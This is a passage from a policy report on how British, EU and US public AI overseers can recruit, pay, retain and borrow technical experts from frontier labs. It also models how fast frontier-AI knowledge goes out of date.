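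Some of the labs' pay also compensates for risk, because nobody can be sure what a share award will be worth when it vests. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $97.17. A person with a family and a mortgage might reasonably value a secure $400,000 as much as a larger sum that is mostly in shares. But few people would give up two-thirds of their expected pay to avoid this risk, and the risk is smaller now that Anthropic's employees can sell shares on the open market.

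### Who accepts less, and who declines

Some researchers accept much lower pay. According to the Federation of American Scientists, many top industry researchers have been looking for university posts despite drastically lower salaries, because companies restrict what they can study and publish. This explanation is plausible, but the Federation gives no numbers, and it had a reason to be optimistic because it was arguing for a laboratory that would recruit such people.

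METR, an American nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, hires from the same pool as the labs but has no shares to give its staff. People who work there have given up equity, presumably in return for independence or work they consider important. Their salaries may still be higher than government pay, because a nonprofit can pay whatever its donors will support. An overseer would be in a similar position only if its exemption let it offer similar salaries.

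A sense of mission gives a public body only a limited advantage in recruiting, because the labs appeal to it too. In its filing, Anthropic warned investors that many employees had joined for its safety mission and that some might leave if they felt the company was not living up to its values. It also asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly worried that AI workers put money before mission. Someone who wants to make AI safer can therefore join Anthropic and also become rich. An overseer has a better chance of recruiting people who doubt that a company can judge its own safety.

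There is less evidence about people who turn government jobs down. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites interviews by RAND, a research organisation, with private-sector recruiters, who agreed emphatically that federal pay was too low. One said their company paid software engineers more than the law allows for any federal GS-15 employee or senior executive. But these recruiters see only the private side of the market, and a government seldom learns about people who never applied. The Department of War does not even have comprehensive data on which of its AI specialists leave, or why.

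People also decline government jobs for reasons other than pay. In the hypothetical example from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the graduate wanted the government job and applied, but heard nothing for more than five weeks and took the private offer because of student loans. Slow hiring also held back the SEC in 2003, after it had raised its salaries.

The share sales may eventually help public bodies, because someone who already has $10 million does not depend on a salary. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, was already wealthy from other investments, and he takes a salary of only about $76,000 and holds no shares in the company. If 1% of the employees with more than $10 million in Anthropic stock spent a few years in government, that would be up to 28 people, enough to lead most of an overseer's technical work. However, they would arrive owning shares in a company they were supposed to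 supervise.

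## What pay exemptions do government AI bodies have now?

As of late 2026, public AI bodies in Britain, the EU and the United States offer lab employees very different terms. Britain pays its AI specialists a supplement that can almost double a civil-service salary. The European Commission mostly uses its ordinary staff contracts. The United States has the power to pay more than either, but its testing centre has little money and has had trouble keeping a director.

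### How AISI builds a salary

Most of AISI's technical offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to AISI's *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for AI researchers and engineers. Each salary consists of a base, which appears to follow the department's ordinary grades, and a technical allowance. The allowance is part of the regular pay cheque, according to AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. AISI also pays an amount equal to 28.97% of the base, excluding the allowance, into the employee's pension.

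| Level | Total salary | Base | Technical allowance | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | about £21,600 |

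The pension rule makes the top salaries less generous than they look. If AISI paid the same percentage on the whole £145,000, the contribution at level 7 would be about £42,000, roughly £20,000 more than it is now. An ordinary civil servant with the same salary, all of it pensionable, would have a better package. But a researcher in their twenties may not care much about a pension, so putting the extra money into salary is probably a sensible way to recruit.

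Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so an employee who moves up to level 7 gets the whole raise as allowance. Earlier AISI advertisements offered the same £145,000 at level 7, with £68,770 in base salary and £76,230 in allowance. The base has since risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount. A new recruit at this level therefore gets a slightly larger pension contribution than before but no more cash, although pay at the labs has risen quickly.

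AISI's technical posts are outside the government's Digital, Data and Technology pay framework, which lets departments pay extra for skills such as software engineering. AISI justifies this by saying the work requires deep expertise in frontier AI. Unlike the Federal Reserve Board's exemption, the arrangement has no statute of its own. That made it quick to set up, but ministers could withdraw it without asking Parliament.

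AISI's top salary of £145,000 may be partly due to the Treasury's approval threshold for high salaries, which was £150,000 until 2025. The threshold is now £174,000, so AISI might be able to raise its top salary by up to 20% before reaching it.

Britain's special pay arrangement for scarce AI talent reaches £145,000, or about $196,000 at $1.35 to the pound. That is almost the same as the $197,200 ceiling on the General Schedule, the ordinary American government pay scale. The British arrangement helps more early in a career. An AISI engineer at level 4 earns about twice the base salary for that grade, whereas the American government often starts new graduates near the bottom of its scale.

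### Hiring without open competition

The British civil service must normally hire through fair and open competition. In 2024 AISI told the Civil Service Commission, the independent regulator of these appointments, that the usual process was too slow for the people it wanted. Other employers hiring such people commonly took one week from application to first day, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

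Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Commission make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. These had usually been for urgent work or rare skills, and for a fixed period. For AISI, the Commission tried a new method, "class approvals", which let AISI appoint a small number of people on its own authority if the type of job and the selection process met agreed conditions, including technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the results, then increased the number of exceptions available to AISI's parent department. It has since offered the same method to other organisations.

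This seems a good way to guard against favouritism while still hiring quickly. An outside regulator sets the conditions and checks whether AISI follows them, and the Commission publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts. The drawback is that people who could have done a job well may never hear about it. The Commission's account also promotes its own flexibility, and it does not include figures on how long AISI takes to hire someone.

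AISI's own hiring process is still fairly demanding. Technical candidates submit a CV and a short statement, complete one or two skills assessments, and have two to four interviews. Fitting all of that into a week would be hard. AISI can sponsor visas and hire people of almost any nationality for technical work, but some posts need security clearances, which usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain.

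Even so, AISI has assembled more than 100 technical staff since 2023, while the Department of Homeland Security took ten years to hire 189 people through its cyber pay system. AISI mostly used existing civil service systems and asked for exceptions where it needed them, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Is AISI keeping its experts?

The public evidence on retention is indirect. The best evidence is an advertisement for a "pay and reward lead", in which AISI describes pay and retention as top priorities for its director and chief technical officer. The person hired will work on the technical allowance, prepare cases for individual senior salaries and help develop "non-standard reward approaches". AISI would be unlikely to create this job if it were satisfied with its pay, though it could also be preparing for a problem that is not yet serious.

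The job pays £44,620, less than a third of what a level 7 researcher earns. The gap reflects AISI's narrow exemption, which covers technical specialists but leaves the people who run the organisation around them on ordinary pay. The department also expects new entrants to start at the bottom of the band. This approach limits costs and is easier to defend politically, but an AI overseer also needs good managers and recruiters, who can leave too.

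AISI has lost some of its best-known scientists. Its careers page lists Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. Two departures in about three years is not many, and the men may not have left for money, but their departures suggest that AISI should plan to replace senior people regularly.

The same page lists no open research jobs. AISI may have filled its posts and be losing few people, or it may have reached the limit of its budget. It is still collecting expressions of interest from researchers who want to study how to control future AI agents.

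Besides salary, AISI offers access to several frontier models before their release, plenty of computing power and opportunities to publish. The Federal Reserve Board uses similar attractions to recruit economists. A lab can offer early access only to its own models, so early access to models from competing labs is one of the few things a public body can give a researcher that a much richer employer cannot.

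### The EU AI Office

The AI Office has less freedom over pay than AISI. It is part of the European Commission, so it follows the EU's general staff rules. Unlike the European Central Bank, it cannot set its own employment conditions, and changing them substantially would require new EU legislation.

The Office has recruited many of its technology specialists as contract agents, who are staff on fixed-term contracts. The EU divides contract agents into four function groups. The highest, function group IV, covers advisory and technical work that requires a university degree, and its grades run from 13 to 18. New recruits in this group typically start on a basic salary of roughly €4,000 to €7,000 a month, depending on experience, or at most about €84,000 a year.

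The actual package is better than this suggests. EU staff pay a tax to the EU instead of national income tax, and many who move to Brussels from another country receive an expatriation allowance worth 16% of the total of their basic salary and certain other payments. This could make the job attractive to a researcher from a country with high taxes and low academic salaries, but it would do little to attract an engineer with an offer from a frontier lab.

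Contract agents in the Commission's own departments can normally stay in that role for no more than six years. Some move to another kind of contract or pass a competition to become permanent officials, but the limit means the Office may lose a good specialist even if both want the specialist to stay. The staff rules also generally require EU citizenship, which excludes many people whom AISI could hire.

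The Commission began recruiting technology specialists for the Office in March 2024 and planned for about 140 staff in total. By 2025 the Office had more than 125, so it could fill most of its posts on ordinary EU pay. But many of these staff do legal, policy or administrative work, and it is not clear how many of the others could assess a frontier model without outside help. That ability matters more now that the Office can enforce the AI Act.

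### Three American routes above the ceiling

US law already gives agencies several ways to pay an AI specialist more than the General Schedule allows. The broadest is critical position pay, which Congress created in 1990 for jobs that are critical to an agency's work and need exceptional expertise. An agency can ask OPM to approve a higher rate for a particular post, up to level I of the Executive Schedule ($253,100 in 2026). The law allows this for at most 800 posts across the government.

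The president can approve pay above level I, but according to OPM, no administration obtained that approval for 36 years. In May 2026 President Trump approved salaries of up to $400,000 for as many as 400 posts. The White House memorandum *Approving Critical Position Pay Authority for National Security Investment Workforce* restricts these posts to "investment programs related to national security". The posts are for investment, engineering, financial and legal professionals who can expand the supply of critical minerals, advanced materials and other strategic goods.

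OPM expects the Department of Commerce, CAISSI's parent, to be one of the agencies that use the new rate. But CAISSI could rely on this memorandum only by reading it very loosely, because testing an AI model is not an investment programme. The president could sign a similar memorandum for AI testers without new legislation. At most half of the 800 posts would remain, less any that agencies already use at the lower rate.

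The memorandum also shows that the government will pay $400,000 when it considers the work urgent enough. If agencies filled all 400 posts at the maximum, the salaries would cost $160 million a year, 16 times CAISSI's annual allocation. The White House provided no new money for the posts, so each agency must pay the salaries from its existing budget.

NIST has another power that fits AI testing much better. Under the law reproduced in FindLaw's *Hiring critical technical experts*, it may hire up to 15 scientists, engineers and other professionals outside the usual appointment and pay rules. The secretary of commerce sets their salaries, up to the vice president's official salary, about $292,000 in 2026. But CAISI shares these 15 posts with the rest of NIST, and the power expires in August 2027, five years after Congress created it.

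| Power | Number of posts | Highest salary | Could it cover AI testers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary critical position pay | 800 across the government | $253,100 | Yes, if OPM approves |
| Memorandum of May 2026 | 400 of those 800 | $400,000 | No, only investment programmes |
| NIST's critical technical experts | 15 | about $292,000 | Yes, until August 2027 |

A salary of $292,000 would close about half the gap between the General Schedule ceiling and what a new PhD can earn at an AI company, but only about an eighth of the gap for a senior researcher.

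### What Congress has proposed

Several bills from 2026 would change the rules on critical technical experts. By early December there was no sign that Congress had passed any of them.

| Bill | Experts exempt from normal pay rules | Progress by the end of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | No limit on numbers | Discussion draft |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363 | 15 for the testing centre | Approved by a House committee |
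| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | No hiring clause | Introduced in the House |
| Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 3952 | 30 across NIST, until the end of 2035 | Introduced in the Senate |

The most generous exemption is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would let the centre hire any number of experts at up to the vice president's salary. It would also remove the limit of 15 and the expiry date from NIST's existing power. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive included the higher salaries in its summary of the draft, along with a budget of $300 million over three years.

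The draft also addresses who controls the money, the problem that made other pay exemptions fail. The centre could charge fees to large frontier developers and licensed private evaluators, and spend the proceeds without a congressional appropriation. The fees could not exceed the cost of the centre's work. This funding arrangement would make the centre more like the Federal Reserve Board and the PCAOB than an ordinary federal office.

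However, the section that creates the centre would expire after three years. A researcher who would have to give up unvested shares might reasonably worry about joining an organisation with a planned end date. The amendment to NIST's hiring power has no expiry date, so if Congress let the centre lapse, NIST could still employ experts at the higher salaries.

Obernolte's narrower bill advanced further in Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) copies the hiring clause almost word for word but keeps a limit of 15 people. These would be in addition to the 15 NIST can already hire, at least until NIST's existing power expires. The bill authorises $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law.

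The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 on 25 June. According to the committee, Obernolte offered and then withdrew two amendments, one to raise the authorisation to $100 million a year and one to let the centre hire as many technical experts as it needed. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he called $20 million "insufficient" but conceded that nobody yet knew how much money or how many experts the centre needed.

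Opposition to high salaries does not seem to have been the main obstacle. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, supported the larger budget. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, he even suggested that the centre should perhaps get more than the amendments proposed, but he did not want the amount to endanger the bill's later progress. Members of both parties voted for an exemption that would let 15 people earn more than a cabinet secretary. It caused no dispute like the one over the PCAOB, probably in part because it covered so few people.

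The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte introduced in July, would create a much more powerful overseer. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write rules for developers' safety plans, license private evaluators and review reports of serious incidents. The secretary of commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could demand a hearing on a provisional order, and the secretary would have to show adequate evidence for it and decide within 30 days of the request.

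That would require capable technical staff at very short notice, yet the bill contains no hiring or pay clause and no appropriation. The registration fee for large developers would cover only the cost of the registration system. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act alone, the new office would have strong powers but would have to pay ordinary salaries, borrow experts from NIST or apply for critical position pay. Obernolte may have expected his other bills to supply the staff.

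The Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, by Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, is more modest. It would double NIST's limit to 30 experts and extend the power to 30 December 2035, but it reserves none of these posts for AI testing. Eight more years of certainty might still help recruitment as much as the 15 extra posts.

### CAISSI's condition

CAISI's small budget leaves it poorly placed to use any of these powers. ABC News reports that it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, and Roll Call describes the 2026 appropriation as "up to" $10 million. Another estimate puts the centre's budget at about $15 million, which is compatible with the lower figure if it includes staff or money from elsewhere in NIST. However, $10 million is the better guide to what Congress intended for the centre itself.

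The centre's budget is small for its workload. President Trump's AI Action Plan gave it 17 assignments, including security research, national security tests and analysis of foreign competitors, according to NIST. If the centre divided its budget equally among them, each would receive less than $600,000 a year. That would pay for two or three experienced engineers, with benefits, and leave very little for computing.

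On 30 September 2026, the centre's careers page listed six teams, none of which was hiring. A National Academies research fellowship, which accepts applicants twice a year, was one remaining way into the team that studies AI in practical use. AISI's careers page also listed no research vacancies, so an empty list is not by itself proof that an organisation is in trouble. But AISI already had a large technical staff, while CAISSI was small and had been losing people.

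In April the government dismissed the centre's new director within days of appointing him. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director alongside his main job. In August members of Congress asked why the centre had stopped publishing its test results.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news website The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

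Some critics told the Associated Press that political officials might now change or suppress the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could be right. A researcher considering a job there in autumn 2026 could not be sure who would run the centre, whether it would publish the work or whether the job would still exist in a year.

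### Pay, budget or politics?

CAISSI's budget limits it more than the pay rules do. If it received all 15 of NIST's special posts and paid each expert the maximum, the posts would cost about $5.7 million, including another 30% for benefits and employer costs. That is more than half of its allocation. If the exemption had no limit on numbers, CAISSI could employ about 26 people on those terms, but only if it spent nothing on computers, offices or other staff.

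A larger budget would help even without a pay exemption. With $100 million a year, the centre could employ 100 people at the General Schedule ceiling for about $26 million including benefits, leaving around $74 million for computing, security and other staff. It would still struggle to recruit senior researchers from the labs, and for perhaps a few dozen posts, the pay rules would then restrict hiring more than the budget.

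AISI is closer to that stage. It can hire quickly, has the money for a large technical team, and is now advertising a job focused on retaining staff. Its experience suggests that a government can build a capable organisation with a fairly small pay exemption if it provides an adequate budget and wants the organisation to succeed.

CAISSI's political problems are harder to offset with pay. A higher salary can compensate someone for an uncertain job, but probably not for a ban on publishing. Even if Congress passed the most generous of these hiring clauses, few good people might apply. CAISSI also employs only US citizens, a limit that neither AISI nor a higher salary can remove, and many of the field's best researchers come from other countries.

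## How fast does knowledge of frontier AI go out of date?

Suppose an AI overseer has the budget and the pay exemption it needs to hire an experienced engineer from a frontier lab. The engineer arrives knowing how the lab trained its newest model and what it plans to try next. Much of this will be out of date within a year or two, while the engineer's grasp of statistics will last a career. The value of an expensive recruit therefore depends on which kind of knowledge the overseer is paying for.

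### Four kinds of knowledge

Statistics, experimental design and basic security practice change slowly. For example, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies how quickly AI tests stop being useful, and the core of its method is the standard error of a proportion, which students learn in a first statistics course.

Methods of evaluating models need rebuilding more often. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, published a set of 170 test tasks in March 2025. By January 2026 it had removed 15 of them, revised 53 and added 73 new ones (METR, 2026). It had also switched from the testing software it built in 2023 to Inspect, a free framework from AISI. Findings can go out of date just as quickly. METR found in early 2025 that AI slowed software developers down, but METR (2026) reports that this is no longer true of newer models.

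Knowledge of training methods and model behaviour goes out of date even faster. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the AI industry, divides the history of large language models into three eras. Developers first improved models mainly by making them larger (early scaling), then trained them to work through problems step by step (reasoning), and then trained them to carry out long tasks with software tools (agentic). An engineer who left a lab before one of these changes has no hands-on experience of what followed.

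Finally, there are unpublished facts about a lab's internal models, such as what they can do and which safety tests they failed. People without access can't learn these facts through study, so a former employee stops learning them on the day they leave.

| Kind of knowledge | Rough time before much of it dates | How an overseer can renew it |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics, experimental design, basic security | A decade or more | Ordinary training |
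| Evaluation methods | One to three years | Building and running tests |
| Training methods and model behaviour | Six months to two years | Research, computing power, contact with labs |
| Unpublished facts about internal models | Months | Access inside the labs |

The times in the table are rough judgements, not measurements. Research on other technical jobs is of limited help. *AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling* (2026) gives technical skills a half-life of roughly two and a half years, meaning they lose half their value in that time. But the figure comes from another source, and the paper uses it to argue for its own method of producing training courses.

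Most jobs probably change more slowly than that. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) compared the 2018 and 2022 editions of O*NET, a US database of occupations. In 54% of the occupations it could match, the list of tasks had not changed. Even where the list changed, workers' old skills may have kept most of their value.

### How quickly the models change

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reported a best score of 8% on the test of the same name, which has difficult questions from many academic subjects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The newer model could use tools, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the test lost most of its room to measure progress in less than two years.

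On other tests too, the best models' scores are now too close to tell apart. Akhtar and colleagues call such tests saturated, and found high saturation in 29 of the 60 they examined. Among tests less than two years old, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This difference was not statistically significant, so much of the saturation may happen in a test's first two years. Tests written by experts seemed to last longer, as did tests with more questions. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, though only four of the 60 tests had secret questions.

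How fast this knowledge goes out of date affects how many people an overseer needs. IFP, an American think tank, estimated the cost of a well-equipped CAISI on the assumption that its tests "can run for many years before needing major updates". Staff could then move on to other work. The assumption looks optimistic, although it may hold for some safety tests. For example, an overseer testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon does not need to rank the five best models. But once every new model passes the test, the results can't show how much more dangerous the latest one is.

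METR measures progress by a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a human expert would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In METR's January 2026 estimates, this horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. A doubling time of 131 days means roughly sevenfold growth in a year and nearly fiftyfold in two. Anthropic describes the same trend in its own models, from tasks of about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that.

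METR has struggled to keep its test hard enough for frontier models. The January version had 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. In May, a little over three months later, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The pace has also increased. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that growth in its index of model capabilities sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. In autumn 2026 METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research from the inside and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 times when models from other labs are included (Lorica,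 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Experts' knowledge may not lose value as fast as models improve. A new model may handle tasks fifty times longer than an earlier one could and still come from training methods that a former lab engineer would recognise. The measurements show most clearly that facts about particular models, and the tests built for them, go out of date quickly. The shift to reasoning models is better evidence that knowledge of training methods also goes out of date, because it changed what the labs' engineers do.

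### What only the labs know

Labs use their best models internally for some time before releasing them. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an internal "Model 2" that was better than Claude Mythos 5, the company's top public model at the time, according to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026). A year earlier, *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, cited an OpenAI model with gold-medal mathematical ability that would stay unreleased for months.

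Using a model before its release also changes how a lab works. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, as saying that internal access to the model Astra let his team bring some plans forward by six months. An outsider who studied only released models would therefore know less about the newest model and how researchers were using it.

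The gap could widen if labs stop releasing their strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. A summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *消息称OpenAI与Anthropic员工警告* (2026), describes a debate about whether to keep future frontier models internal. Keeping them internal might be safer for the public, but it would end the main way outside experts now learn about new models.

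However, competing labs soon learn each other's secrets. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which one lab makes an advance and the others work out how and copy it. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. An overseer can study the internals of an open-weight model without asking a company's permission. But even if that model scores about as well as a closed one, an overseer cannot learn from it how the closed one was trained, and Epoch AI's comparison presumably misses most models that labs have never released.

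Labs sometimes publish what they know. In November 2026 OpenAI released figures on its pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text before the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that labs rarely share such data.

A lab's publications can differ in important ways from what it knows. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. A regulator with only the public report would not have known how close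 Anthropic was to a factor of two.

### A simple model of ageing knowledge

The following model is an illustration, not a measurement. Assume that a recruit's frontier knowledge is fully current on the day they leave a lab, that nothing refreshes it and that it has a half-life of h months. After t months, a fraction 2^(−t/h) of it is still current. The average over a stay of T months is then:

average currency = (1 − 2^(−T/h)) / ((T/h) × ln 2)

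Here ln 2 is about 0.69. Nobody knows the value of h for frontier AI, so the table gives results for three possible values. The longest, 30 months, is the figure for technical skills in general.

| Length of stay | Half-life of 6 months | Half-life of 12 months | Half-life of 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 54% | 72% | 87% |
| 2 years | 34% | 54% | 77% |
| 4 years | 18% | 34% | 60% |

Every replacement takes time, so an overseer should replace its experts less often than these numbers alone would justify. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that even the US government's faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A top-level security clearance can take six months to more than a year.

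Slow hiring leaves a post empty, but candidates who keep working at a lab while they wait stay up to date. Once they have left the lab, waiting for a clearance or learning the job takes up the months when their knowledge is most current. Learning the job can take more than a year, as it did at the SEC.

The next table assumes that knowledge has a half-life of 12 months and that recruits contribute nothing during an initial period, then work at full productivity. Each percentage is the average currency of a recruit's knowledge over the whole stay, counting the unproductive months as zero.

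| Length of stay | No time lost | First 6 months lost | First 12 months lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 72% | 30% | 0% |
| 2 years | 54% | 33% | 18% |
| 3 years | 42% | 28% | 18% |
| 4 years | 34% | 23% | 16% |

If a recruit's first six months are lost, the best length of stay is about a year and a half. It rises to just under two years if the post is also empty for six months between recruits. If the first year is lost, the best length of stay is just under two and a half years. Cutting the lost time from a year to six months nearly doubles the value of a two-year stay, so an overseer may gain more from faster vetting than from persuading people to stay longer.

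In the model, knowledge decays smoothly, but in practice someone who leaves a lab just before a new training method arrives may fall behind almost at once. The model also counts only frontier knowledge. If half of a job's value comes from statistics and other lasting skills, average usefulness over four years, with no time lost, is 67% instead of 34%. That favours longer stays for measurement scientists and auditors than for people hired to explain the newest training methods.

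### What slows the decay

Anything that refreshes an expert's knowledge in effect lengthens its half-life. If an overseer could extend the half-life from 12 months to 30, the average share of an expert's knowledge that is still current over a four-year stay would rise from 34% to 60%, without any new hires.

Early access to models is the most obvious way to do this, and AISI already has it for some models. But according to IFP, the American cybersecurity agency CISA still had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos weeks after its release. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a single time-horizon evaluation, so getting access only a few days before release leaves little time for testing. Testing a finished model shows how it behaves, but often not how the lab trained it.

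Doing research helps the overseer's staff keep their knowledge up to date, because they have to learn current methods to run their own experiments. A public body can also develop tools that leading evaluators adopt, as AISI did with Inspect.

Such research needs computing power, and keeping up with how the labs work may cost more than governments expect. According to Liberty, the median OpenAI researcher was using AI worth more than $600 a day at public prices in August 2026. At $600 a day, 250 working days would cost $150,000 per person, or $15 million for 100 researchers. IFP's proposed annual budget of $84 million for CAISI sets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or roughly $6 million for all computing, including the tests themselves.

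Besides borrowing employees from the labs, an overseer could place its own staff inside them. Anthropic has tried this with private evaluators. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

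But METR's access was restricted, and Anthropic could redact what METR published. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Government inspectors might face similar limits on what they could tell colleagues. The overseer would then depend heavily on a few people and lose their knowledge when they left.

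### Is central banking really so different?

Central banks seem to have an easier time keeping their experts' knowledge current, because the basic methods of economics, accounting and credit analysis last for decades. An economist who joins the Federal Reserve Board can stay for 20 years and keep up by reading journals and doing research. An AI engineer who spent 20 years in government and kept up the same way would miss most of what the labs learned.

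Knowledge of banking and auditing also goes out of date, so the contrast with AI is easy to overstate. Many bank supervisors misjudged complex mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis, and several central banks then had to buy bonds on a scale that few of their staff had dealt with before. Even auditing changes enough that Goelzer worried about the PCAOB's low turnover. AI is also making financial supervisors' knowledge go out of date faster. IFP reports that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve hastily called bank chief executives to a meeting after Anthropic and OpenAI released models with much stronger hacking abilities in 2026.

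Central banks also have better access to private information. A bank supervisor can require a bank to hand over its loan records and internal risk estimates, so experienced examiners keep learning about new products from the banks that sell them. AISI and the American testing centre depend on the labs' cooperation for comparable information. The EU AI Office has legal powers to demand information, which help its experts stay current in a way that higher pay alone would not.

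## Can staff on loan from AI labs fill the gap?

An AI overseer could get current knowledge by borrowing an engineer who was working at a lab last month. A loan, or secondment, also eases the pay problem, because the engineer has a well-paid job to return to and may keep receiving company shares in the meantime. But those shares give the engineer a financial stake in a company the overseer supervises.

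### US Tech Force

OPM launched US Tech Force in December 2025 to bring technologists into federal agencies. It mainly recruits people early in their careers for two-year jobs, but partner companies can also nominate their employees for temporary government service. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) reports that more than 20 companies had joined by March, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and that the government was recruiting over 100 managers from them.

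The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, describes terms under which nominees take unpaid leave from their companies for one or two years and become full federal employees on government salaries. OPM expected them to work at grade GS-14, which pays at most $187,093 in Washington. They also formally remain employees of their companies, so the shares they were granted earlier continue to vest.

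Keeping those shares can be worth more than a raise. The engineer in the earlier example, with about $1.6 million in unvested Anthropic options, would lose roughly $800,000 a year by resigning, but none of that if the company allowed leave on these terms. The most generous American pay exemption, which raises the government's pay ceiling from $197,200 to $400,000, would add at most $202,800 a year, about a quarter as much. Letting the engineer keep the options also costs the government nothing.

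So far, Tech Force has brought in few people from companies. By June 2026, it had hired about 200 technologists, but OPM had brought in only one directly from an industry partner. By November, about 500 recruits were working for agencies, half the target for the first group, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). One official blamed slow onboarding, and another blamed the legal preference for military veterans. The November total does not separate company nominees from other recruits, so it is weak evidence that companies are willing to lend people. Tech Force also exists to modernise the government's own technology, which is less sensitive work than judging a recruit's employer or its rivals.

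### Other ways to borrow an expert

The American government has several older routes, and they differ mainly in who can lend staff and who pays them.

| Route | Who pays | Usual limit on time | Can a frontier lab lend staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Force leave | Agency | One to two years | Yes |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Agency, lender or both | Two years, renewable once | No |
| Expert or consultant | Agency, or the outside employer if the person waives government pay | Two years, or no limit for on-call work | Yes |
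| NIST guest researcher | Usually the home organisation | Set by agreement | Yes, with limits on the work |

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets agencies borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and some research centres. LawAI explains that the Act excludes for-profit companies, even public benefit corporations such as Anthropic. The lender must have employed the person for at least 90 days. Some IPA staff become federal employees during the loan, while others remain employed by the lender. They can lead projects but cannot supervise federal employees. METR could probably lend evaluators this way, so the IPA suits an overseer that wants testing skills. However, the overseer cannot use it to borrow someone who trains models at a frontier lab.

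An agency can appoint an expert or consultant from anywhere, including a lab. It can pay them up to the top base rate for GS-15, or they can work unpaid and keep their lab salary. However, they cannot do work that the agency's regular employees already do, which is awkward for an overseer because its regular employees test models.

Some of these people can also become "special government employees", a legal status for people whom an agency expects to need for no more than 130 days in a year. Its main advantage is that a company can keep paying them for days they work for the government, even if the government pays them too.

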